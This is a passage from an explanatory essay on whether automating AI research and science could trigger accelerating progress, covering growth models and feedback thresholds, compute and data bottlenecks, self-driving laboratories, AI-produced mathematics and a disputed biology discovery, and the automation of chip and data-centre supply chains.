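| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 90 |
| 3 | 47.5 | 72.9 |
| 8 | 40.2 | 43.0 |
| 9 | 40.1 | 38.7 |
| 20 | 40.0 | 12.2 |

The robot is far ahead at first, but the person overtakes it on the ninth day because the robot can never pick the top 40 apples. Anyone who could hire both should start with the robot and switch to the person on the fourth day, when the robot would pick only 3.75 more apples and a person taking over would pick 4.75.

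The robot did in three days what would have taken a person about seven, so its work is worth about a week of human labour. Running it for another three days would not add a second week, because it would pick fewer than 7 more apples. Once the person takes over, they still pick a tenth of what is left each day, so the robot has given them a head start but has not made them any faster.

In most other models, better AI permanently speeds up research, but in the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI brings a burst of progress that fades until a more capable generation arrives. If new generations arrive often enough, these bursts could look like steady acceleration. METR's doubling might therefore be a lasting change in the speed of research, or it might continue only as long as each new generation can make advances that the last one couldn't.

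Some evidence for the model comes from a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, 77 successive records have reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21 per cent and has since spread to much larger models. AI systems helped with four recent records. One of their changes replaced loops with faster library functions and saved about 1.2 per cent. Another merged two operations on the graphics processor and saved about 0.9 per cent.

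The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try to improve his small training program. In two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11 per cent more efficient. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. Small gains can still be valuable at scale. Google's AlphaEvolve, another AI system, found a better way to schedule computing tasks, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power worldwide.

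Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that in March 2026 agents could make progress on a well-studied problem equivalent to between a week and a month of professional work. Newer models may achieve more, and METR saw no sign of obstacles that would stop progress over the following year, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out several things that could matter. It doesn't include the help AI gives to researchers, which is still how Anthropic mostly uses it. It assumes a fixed set of possible improvements, whereas a human discovery like Muon can create new easy ones for agents to find. It also omits the scarce computing power that researchers need for their experiments.

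AI agents should do best where they can test ideas cheaply and quickly. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find the initial training of large models harder, because a company may have to pay for a very large run to test whether an idea works at full scale. If agents could find 95 of 100 possible improvements to AI, people would still have to find the other five, unless the improvements already found were enough to build a more capable agent.

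## When automated research would speed itself up

Machines that could design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion, though Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. Each advance can make the next one harder to find, and that difficulty can grow faster than the machines improve. AI companies could therefore automate all of their research and still see progress slow every year. Research could also speed itself up while people still do part of it. Whether AI research can run without people and whether it would accelerate therefore need separate evidence.

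### From Jones's equation to a loop

Jones's equation for the growth of ideas also works for AI research. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that A doubles when a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Let R stand for research effort, whether it comes from people or machines. Then

growth of A = α × R^λ ÷ A^β

As before, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1 and research effort stays fixed, then once algorithms are twice as good, they improve at half the rate.

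Now suppose AI running on a fixed stock of chips does all the research. If better algorithms also let AI run on less computing power, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. The table gives the growth rate after A doubles once, with λ = 1 and the original growth rate set at 100.

| β | Fixed number of human researchers | AI researchers that double with A |
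|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 141 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |

Research speeds itself up only in the first row, where λ is larger than β. The ratio λ ÷ β is the *return to research*, and it can be estimated from growth rates. When algorithms improve at a steady rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. The return to research is therefore the growth rate of algorithms divided by the growth rate of research effort. If algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, the return is above 1, and fully automated research should accelerate. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this the conventional test.

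Eth and Davidson applied the test, using the number of human researchers to measure effort, and concluded that AI software probably passes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reach a similar conclusion from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. The central estimates of the return are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. Two of the three 90 per cent intervals extend below 1, one of them to 0.38.

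Using the average of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated research would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. The first doubling of A would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. However, the average value of λ is 1.40, so twice as many researchers would make discoveries 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe if researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and the return to research stayed the same, research would still speed itself up, but the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months. With a return below 1, each doubling would take longer than the one before.

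The return could be lower than these estimates because computing power was growing quickly during the period they cover, and some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more chips. It could be higher because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, which could bias the result either way.

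Even if the return is below 1 and the loop can't sustain itself, full automation could cause a large burst of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's models. Leading AI companies employ only thousands. If automation increased research effort just 100-fold, with λ at 1 and β at 2, algorithms that had been improving threefold a year would improve 100-fold in about eleven months, instead of more than four years. By then the pace would have fallen back to threefold a year, and it would keep falling. This example assumes that nothing else limits the research.

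### Adding capability to the loop

Counting copies of AI researchers makes sense only if AI does all the research. While people and AI work together, the relevant measure is how much a more capable model adds to their combined effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore include capability in the feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which adds to research effort, which leads to better algorithms.

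Suppose that algorithms improve by 1 per cent and that this ends up raising research effort by e per cent. In Jones's equation, the extra effort raises the growth rate of algorithms by λ × e per cent, while the greater difficulty lowers it by β per cent. Growth speeds up if λ × e is larger than β, or in other words if the return to research times e is above 1. Since e depends on how much algorithms add to capability and how much capability adds to research effort, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

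return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

Acceleration is self-sustaining if it continues with no growth in outside inputs, such as researchers or computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into this condition. They assume that algorithms and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the return to research is 1. They measure capability with the ECI and use 6.5 for its response to algorithms, so a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 ECI points. They take the 6.5 from how ECI scores rise with computing power, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more chips do.

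The threshold for the remaining term is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent more research effort for each ECI point. To gain one point, algorithms have to get roughly 15 per cent better. With a return of 1, improving them further at the same rate then takes about 15 per cent more research effort. Progress slows unless the more capable AI adds at least that much.

Nobody has measured how much research effort an ECI point adds, so Cunningham and colleagues instead use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI gave engineers any uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15 per cent. They conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

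A loop below the threshold can still speed up research. At 9 per cent per point, the loop has about 56 per cent of the strength it needs to reach the threshold. If companies kept adding staff and chips at a steady rate, the resulting improvement in algorithms would lead to 56 per cent as much improvement again, which would lead to another 31 per cent, and so on. Algorithms would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without feedback. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is therefore compatible with a loop that couldn't keep going without more staff and chips.

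Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold with a different model. He calculates a "reproduction number". In an epidemic, this is the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Here it is how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Gains grow from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

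In Burtsev's model, hiring more people or buying more chips can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company could therefore progress quickly while below the threshold, or cross it some time before anyone noticed the acceleration. Gains also can't contribute to research until a new model is built. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a new generation takes six months, gains can grow by at most 50% every six months, no matter how many AI researchers there are.

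Companies also learn from one another, so the industry could cross the threshold even if no company would do so alone. Suppose there are two companies, and each unit of improvement at one leads to 0.8 units of further improvement there and 0.3 units at the other. The total is 1.1 units, which is above the threshold of 1 even though the 0.8 within each company is below it. Measuring only the improvement within one company could miss this.

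### Testing the 15 per cent threshold

In a note published by METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The feedback would look weaker under other assumptions. The top of the range in METR's survey was an uplift of 2, which over 16 points gives about 4 per cent per point instead of 9. Uplift also measures only how much more people get done, while research needs computing power too. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training models. If people's work counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift adds only about 3 per cent per point.

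Using other estimates of how fast algorithms improve could change the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues list several, but they don't calculate the threshold each one implies. The table gives those thresholds, keeping their assumption that research effort triples every year. The first three rows cover only the initial training of models.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
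|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the threshold falls to 7 per cent. The observed 9 per cent would exceed it, so self-sustaining acceleration might already have begun. With an uplift of only 2, the observed 4 per cent would still be too low.

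Whether AI research has crossed the threshold depends on numbers nobody knows well. This recalculation doesn't show that it has, and there are reasons to doubt the combination of numbers that would put it there. The tenfold estimate dates from 2026, and research effort may also have been growing faster than threefold by then. If effort was growing tenfold too, the return to research would again be 1 and the threshold 15 per cent.

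The tenfold estimate also fits badly with the other numbers. If a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 ECI points, a tenfold improvement each year would add about 15 points a year. Claude took more than a year to gain 16 points, between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, and some of that gain presumably came from extra training compute. If algorithms do improve tenfold each year, each 1 per cent improvement probably adds less to capability than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would put the threshold above 7 per cent.

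An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to grow, since GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-4 did, while the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 made little difference. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at a factor of about 4 in March 2026 and about 12 in October. If both estimates were right, and the company's models gained fewer than seven ECI points in between, the response over those months was above 15 per cent per point. But the October figure came from informal polls, so it is weak evidence and mainly a reason to measure the response properly.

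Chan and colleagues also believe that AI research is still below the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues for this, so theirs isn't an independent estimate. On the present evidence, the loop is more likely to be below the threshold than above it, but a small change would be enough to move it across.

### Computing power for experiments

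Even if AI could do all the thinking in AI research, companies would still need computing power to test its ideas. Suppose a company's staff can design 100 experiments a month and its chips can run 100. If AI designs 10,000 instead, the chips can still run only 100. The company gains by choosing the best 100, but the number of chips soon limits that gain.

How much the need for testing limits automated research depends on how easily more thinking can replace it. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits output no matter how much of the other is added. In that case, better software alone could not cause an explosion unless ideas got easier to find as research advanced, and they usually get harder to find.

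Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used more of it per researcher. From the size of this shift, Whitfill and Wu calculated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

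But as the leading models grew, realistic tests of new ideas may have needed more computing power too. Whitfill and Wu accounted for this by counting how many experiments the companies could run at close to full size, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments at all.

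The data, only 27 observations with one for each company and year, can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess how much computing power went into research. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for all four companies in every year. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they admit that the second result "could be badly wrong" because of it. The ratio is in doubt even for OpenAI. Epoch AI later estimated, in a figure Cunningham and colleagues cite, that about 90 per cent of the company's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs.

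The calibration would also depend on whether research work can easily replace computing power. Suppose people's work accounts for a third of research effort today. As AI made such work abundant, its share would grow if it could easily replace computing power. If the two can't replace each other, the share would shrink towards zero, and further gains in AI capability would add hardly any research effort.

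One way around the problem is to learn more from small experiments. If a company could learn as much from a run a thousandth the size of its largest one, it could test a thousand ideas with the computing power it would otherwise need to test one. But Whitfill and Wu show that a one-off gain like this doesn't remove the limit, so AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests. Researchers can already make such predictions for some properties of large models, but nobody knows how far this can go.

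Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could find out more by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper way would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Training scale, data and time

Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that progress in algorithms had been faster for large models than for small ones. The transformer, for example, brings large gains when a company trains a model with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when it doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which

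capability = T × (A or T, whichever is smaller)

where T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the company gets more chips. Automated research might then discover excellent algorithms that nobody has the computing power to use.

The past may not be a good guide here. Companies were buying more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that worked well at large scale. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would look for methods that worked well in small runs, and it might find them.

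Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly replaced internet text by having models attempt problems and learn from successful attempts. This method suits AI research well, since a computer can often check whether a change made training faster, whereas in biology a model may have to wait for a laboratory experiment. A shortage of data is therefore less likely to stop AI from getting better at AI research than at everything else.

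Some researchers think data matters even more than this, because much of what looks like progress in algorithms comes from better data. Filtering out bad text can probably help only once. But companies are still learning how to build good practice problems for AI, and AI could help make more of them.

Research also takes time. A large training run can last three months or more, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished. These delays are a problem for any forecast based on millions of AI researchers. Taken literally, Jones's equation implies that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress at once, and economists have tested equations like it mainly on industries that grew by a few per cent a year. Companies can avoid some of the delay by improving a model they have already trained, but nobody has direct evidence of how much time that would save.

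### When gains don't spread

The loop could also speed up one part of AI research and then be held back by the parts that AI can't improve. Suppose a training process has two steps that take 50 hours each. If AI makes one of them 100 times faster, the whole process drops from 100 hours to 50.5, and speeding up that step further would save at most another half hour. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other step too. Some steps also have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

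METR has seen something like this in the public competition to train a small language model quickly. Each 1 per cent of extra speed from human contributors cost roughly $2,500. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This evidence comes from one task, which people had already optimised heavily, and the agents' curve comes from one run. Still, it suggests that spending more on the same agents strengthens the loop only for a short time.

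AI research could keep speeding itself up and still leave most of the economy unchanged, if AI improved mainly at the skills that research needs. It might solve old problems in mathematics and help chemists design materials while making slow progress in messier fields. Most technological development would then still need people. But a narrow system could also discover a way for AI to learn from much less data, and AI's progress could then spread quickly to other kinds of work.

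### Loops through chips and investment

The loop described so far involves only software and holds the number of chips fixed. But AI can also help design better chips, and the money it earns can pay for more of them. Davidson, who co-wrote the software study with Eth, models these wider loops with Halperin and two other economists in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if all these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

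A weak software loop could therefore be enough if the other loops made up for it. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of the loops add up. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the investment loops had 0.5, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but their total of 1.1 could. The investment loops would also relieve some of the bottlenecks, because companies could use income from AI to buy computing power for experiments and training.

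Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives its authors' personal estimates of the chance that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself once AI had automated the relevant work. The estimates are about 50 per cent for software, about 65 per cent for better chip technology and about 80 per cent for producing more chips. The loops with the highest odds are also the slowest, because a company can start using better software almost at once, while new chips need factories that take years to build.

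In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with just 5 per cent automation in other sectors, leads to a "singularity", or infinite growth, within six years. Real growth can't be infinite, so the result is better understood as a sign that progress would become extremely fast before some limit outside the model stopped it. They also find that tasks which are hard to automate don't prevent the singularity if automation spreads quickly enough. However, the simulation's speed of automation is an assumption, and there is little evidence about which tasks will be automated last.

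Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not be enough to cause one on its own. In their analysis, machines that could make more machines would raise growth a great deal even without new ideas.

The loop through the whole economy is hard to see in the data so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. The loop through AI companies' budgets is much easier to see. The companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI computing power about 3.3-fold. Because the companies still get most of their money from investors, much of this growth depends on what people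 expect AI to do later.

The wider loops also depend on things that software can't speed up by itself. For example, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The simulation's 5 per cent automation is also harder to reach than it sounds, because it has to happen in sectors outside software, where AI can't test most of its ideas by running a program.

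## Automating research outside AI

Scientists and engineers develop most technology with materials, living things, prototypes and field trials. A chemist has to bake a new battery material before anyone knows whether it holds a charge, and a plant breeder has to wait for the harvest. AI can suggest what to try in either field, but a person or a machine still has to run the experiment.

Research that depends on physical experiments is harder to automate than AI research. Faster thinking doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. Success is also harder to check, because a measurement of a grey powder, for example, contains noise and may have several explanations. A person or robot also has to load samples, clean glassware and clear jams. Mistakes can do more harm too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a wrong instruction to a laboratory robot can break instruments, use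 up rare materials or put people in danger, whereas a false sentence is merely unwelcome.

### One round in a self-driving laboratory

A *self-driving laboratory* combines robots and instruments with software that uses each result to choose the next experiment. The best-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes powders of inorganic compounds. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) described it in *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials*.

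The A-Lab's software starts with a compound that, according to calculations, should be stable. It proposes a recipe based on databases, published research and earlier experiments, including failed ones. *Materials Informatics* (2026) describes this method as typical of such laboratories. Robotic arms mix the starting powders and heat them in a furnace. An instrument then fires X-rays at the product, and software compares the resulting pattern with the one the compound should give. If less than half of the powder seems to be the right compound, the software picks another recipe and the arms start again.

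The recipe most likely to work isn't always the best one to try next, because a failure can also be informative. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a general rule for self-driving laboratories. In simplified form, the laboratory should run the experiment with the highest score, where

score = expected value of the result + value of the information − cost − risk

Here is an invented example for a laboratory whose current recipe works fairly well:

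| Next experiment | Result | Information | Cost | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly hotter furnace | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Untried starting material | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The hotter furnace would probably bring a small improvement. The new starting material will probably fail, but testing it would show whether a whole family of recipes is worth exploring, so the laboratory does that first. People still decide what counts as a valuable result and how much risk is acceptable.

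Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the products and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. It found that the lab's software had analysed the X-ray patterns unreliably. The predictions also assumed that each element would have its own place in the crystal, but elements in real materials often share places. Many of the "new" compounds were probably disordered versions of the predicted ones, which chemists already knew. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could have analysed the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

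The robots had mixed and heated the powders as intended, so the dispute was mainly about the measurements. Misreading results is a serious weakness in a closed loop, because the software chooses each experiment based on its interpretation of the previous results, and the laboratory can spend weeks pursuing a mistake.

### What newer laboratories still need people for

Newer laboratories are faster and more flexible. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes seven that the materials researcher Edward Sargent and his colleagues have built. In one recent project, they looked for catalysts for using electricity to turn carbon dioxide into other chemicals. Robots made the metal alloy powders, and the laboratory tested 30 catalysts side by side in two hours. A machine-learning model then learned from the results which kinds of catalyst were promising. Scientists could inspect and edit this model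 directly, and they added what they knew about the molecules that form during the reaction. *The convergent laboratory* presents this human contribution, rather than the automation alone, as the key innovation. The project is good evidence that chemists' knowledge still helps, but not that the search would have failed without it.

A bigger limitation is that most self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures they were built for, and switching to a different kind of experiment takes a lot of manual engineering. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to automate this step. Instead of programming the machines, people give the system a scientific goal, and it designs, configures and operates a laboratory setup. Its developers demonstrated it with different robots, from a single workstation to laboratories where several robots work together, and used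 it in a real experiment to make quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals. One real synthesis, reported by the system's own developers, can't show how well it would handle unfamiliar chemistry. But reconfiguring equipment was one of the main jobs left for people, and it now looks possible to automate.

AI may also be getting better at interpreting measurements, the step that went wrong at the A-Lab. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw data and a two-sentence prompt. Claude returned results in 23 and 19 minutes, and they matched the laboratory's analysis, with a purity of 96.4 per cent against 96.33. These were routine tests of a compound's identity and purity, so they were probably easier than recognising a material nobody has seen before.

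*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the term "dark laboratory" for a laboratory that can keep running and deal with its own faults. Some systems can already detect faults, but they can't yet recover from them reliably, and high-risk actions still need human oversight. If a robot drops a vial once a day and a technician takes five minutes to clear it up, the laboratory uses very little labour, but it would stop on the first day without the technician.

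### Mathematics and machine-checked proofs

Mathematics needs no apparatus. If a person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check that every step follows from earlier ones.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, most of them produced by an unreleased model with little human help. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company says the average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. If all the claims are correct, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those it tried.

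About 42 per cent of the main results had a complete Lean proof, a figure that Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave at the end of November. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives 162 checked manuscripts, while Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* gives 300 checked results. The apparent inconsistency probably comes from swapped labels, since 162 is 44 per cent of the 372 problems and 300 is 42 per cent of the 722 manuscripts.

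Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the unchecked manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

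Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard was much more enthusiastic and thought the release had begun a new era in mathematics. These opinions are compatible, because a badly written proof can still be right, and a few major results could matter more than hundreds of weak ones.

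One of the biggest and best-supported claims concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The proof rules out zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to exclude them. It has a Lean version that an outsider has also checked, and the formal statement of the theorem is only nine lines long, which leaves little room for a mistake about what it means. People edited the written paper to make it easier to read, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

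Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, it is an unproved conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator wrote "odd numbers" instead of "primes", the statement would be trivial, and Lean would accept a proof of it. As of 10 October, Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

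Something similar had already happened with the proof OpenAI announced in September for the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen still believes the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

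Later that autumn, five physicists assessed another OpenAI proof, which showed that Yang–Mills theory, a basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. They checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and accepted the result, without claiming to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that the proof builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten guesses that the other half of the problem, which has no such groundwork, is still far from solved.

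In these cases, people's work has shrunk from finding and checking a proof to checking that it proves the right thing. They may also be losing some of the work of choosing questions. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the problems itself, because those problems were so specific or went against what experts believed. Many mathematicians also care about understanding proofs, and large numbers of unreadable ones don't help with that. But a result can be useful for technology even if nobody understands it. If a proof guarantees that a faster algorithm works, engineers can use the algorithm without reading the proof.

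### The enzyme dispute

Anthropic's claim to a discovery in biology is harder to assess. In September 2026, the company announced that Claude had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists had asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, which were then narrowed to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembled the microbial system behind CRISPR, a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

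Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They hadn't published their findings, but they had shared key results with Claude while regularly using it to write code and draft manuscripts. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. He also said that, more than a year earlier, his group had found the RNA molecules that Anthropic considered central to Claude's discovery.

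Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists couldn't see them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. It accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims to have discovered only the repeating pattern beside it. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work.

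Specialists had thought the finding worth years of study. Anthropic says Claude reached it independently, while Mestre suspects that Claude may have depended on their unpublished research. Either way, the work needed people. Researchers had collected the DNA from oceans, soil and other habitats, and Anthropic's scientists set the direction of the search and did the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes. Anthropic's new biology laboratory is also studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with minimal human involvement, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*.

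### Which research could stop needing people first

Mathematics and theoretical computer science are the fields most likely to stop needing people first, because the work can be done on a computer and programs can do most of the checking. Searching existing data, such as DNA databases, could follow, but many findings will remain guesses until someone tests them in a laboratory. Laboratory work that tries many variations on a standard recipe, for a catalyst or an alloy, could come next if machines can be made to read the results reliably and recover from faults. Research that needs new apparatus, large prototypes or work outdoors will probably depend on people longest, because automating it requires machines that can build and repair things in unfamiliar situations.

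This order also depends on how much human work an experiment needs, not just on how long it takes. A ten-year test of whether a coating rusts needs almost no work once it has begun, while a ten-minute experiment may need skilled manual work throughout. In a laboratory that tests metal parts for a week at a time, a person might spend one hour loading the machine, and people might spend a 40-hour week after each test deciding what to try next.

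| Who does the work | Tests a year | Hours of human work a year |
|---|---|---|
| People plan and load | 26 | 1,066 |
| AI plans at once, people load | 52 | 52 |
| AI plans at once, robots load | 52 | 0 |

AI doubles the pace by removing the week of planning before each test, but each test still takes a week, so even infinitely fast thinking couldn't fit more than 52 tests, one after another, into a year. The robots then remove the last of the human labour without making the research any faster. More machines would allow more tests at the same time, but each round would still wait a week for the results of the last one.

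Slow experiments limit how fast technology can improve, even when nobody has to work on them. Clinical trials would still need people as patients even if machines did all the work. Waiting for results could also delay the point when technology stops needing human labour. If robots that can replace the last technicians require twenty successive rounds of durability tests, and each round takes two years, the robots will take forty years to develop, no matter how clever the AI designing them is.

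## Machines that make and repair machines

A robot that replaced the last laboratory technician would still need spare parts, electricity and repairs, and so would the computers that controlled it. For production and maintenance to continue without people, machines would have to do the work at every stage from mining to running data centres, including making more such machines.

### From quartz to a working data centre

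Planned Obsolescence traces AI's supply chain back to high-purity quartz. Most of the silicon in chips comes from more ordinary quartz, while the purest kind is used to make the crucibles that hold the molten silicon. Machines already do part of the mining. At some iron ore mines in Western Australia, the haul trucks drive themselves, and controllers monitor them from Perth, more than a thousand kilometres away. But people still have to be at the mine to repair the trucks and deal with whatever the machines can't.

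Furnaces and chemical plants turn quartz into very pure silicon. Other machines melt it, draw it out slowly as one large crystal and saw the crystal into wafers. Computers control most of these steps, while people load the furnaces, look for faults and maintain the equipment.

The plants that turn wafers into chips are among the most automated workplaces. Overhead vehicles carry sealed boxes of wafers from machine to machine, through hundreds of steps that take several months. Yet TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips for AI, employed more than 75,000 people at the end of 2023. That number includes researchers and office staff, so it doesn't show how many people a running plant needs. In his debate with Cotra, Lee guessed that machines already do most of the routine work, and that plants still need people because the machines sometimes break, including at night.

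Power stations also need people to handle fuel, respond to alarms and make repairs, as Una's account of an abandoned coal plant showed. An American nuclear plant typically employs several hundred people. Other crews maintain power lines, and others climb poles and crawl under buildings to replace fibre-optic cables.

In a data centre, software can work around many faults by itself, for example by moving a program onto working chips. When Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors, 419 unexpected failures interrupted the work in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Only three of them needed significant human intervention, according to Meta's technical report. But technicians still replace broken chips by hand, and somebody has to make the replacements.

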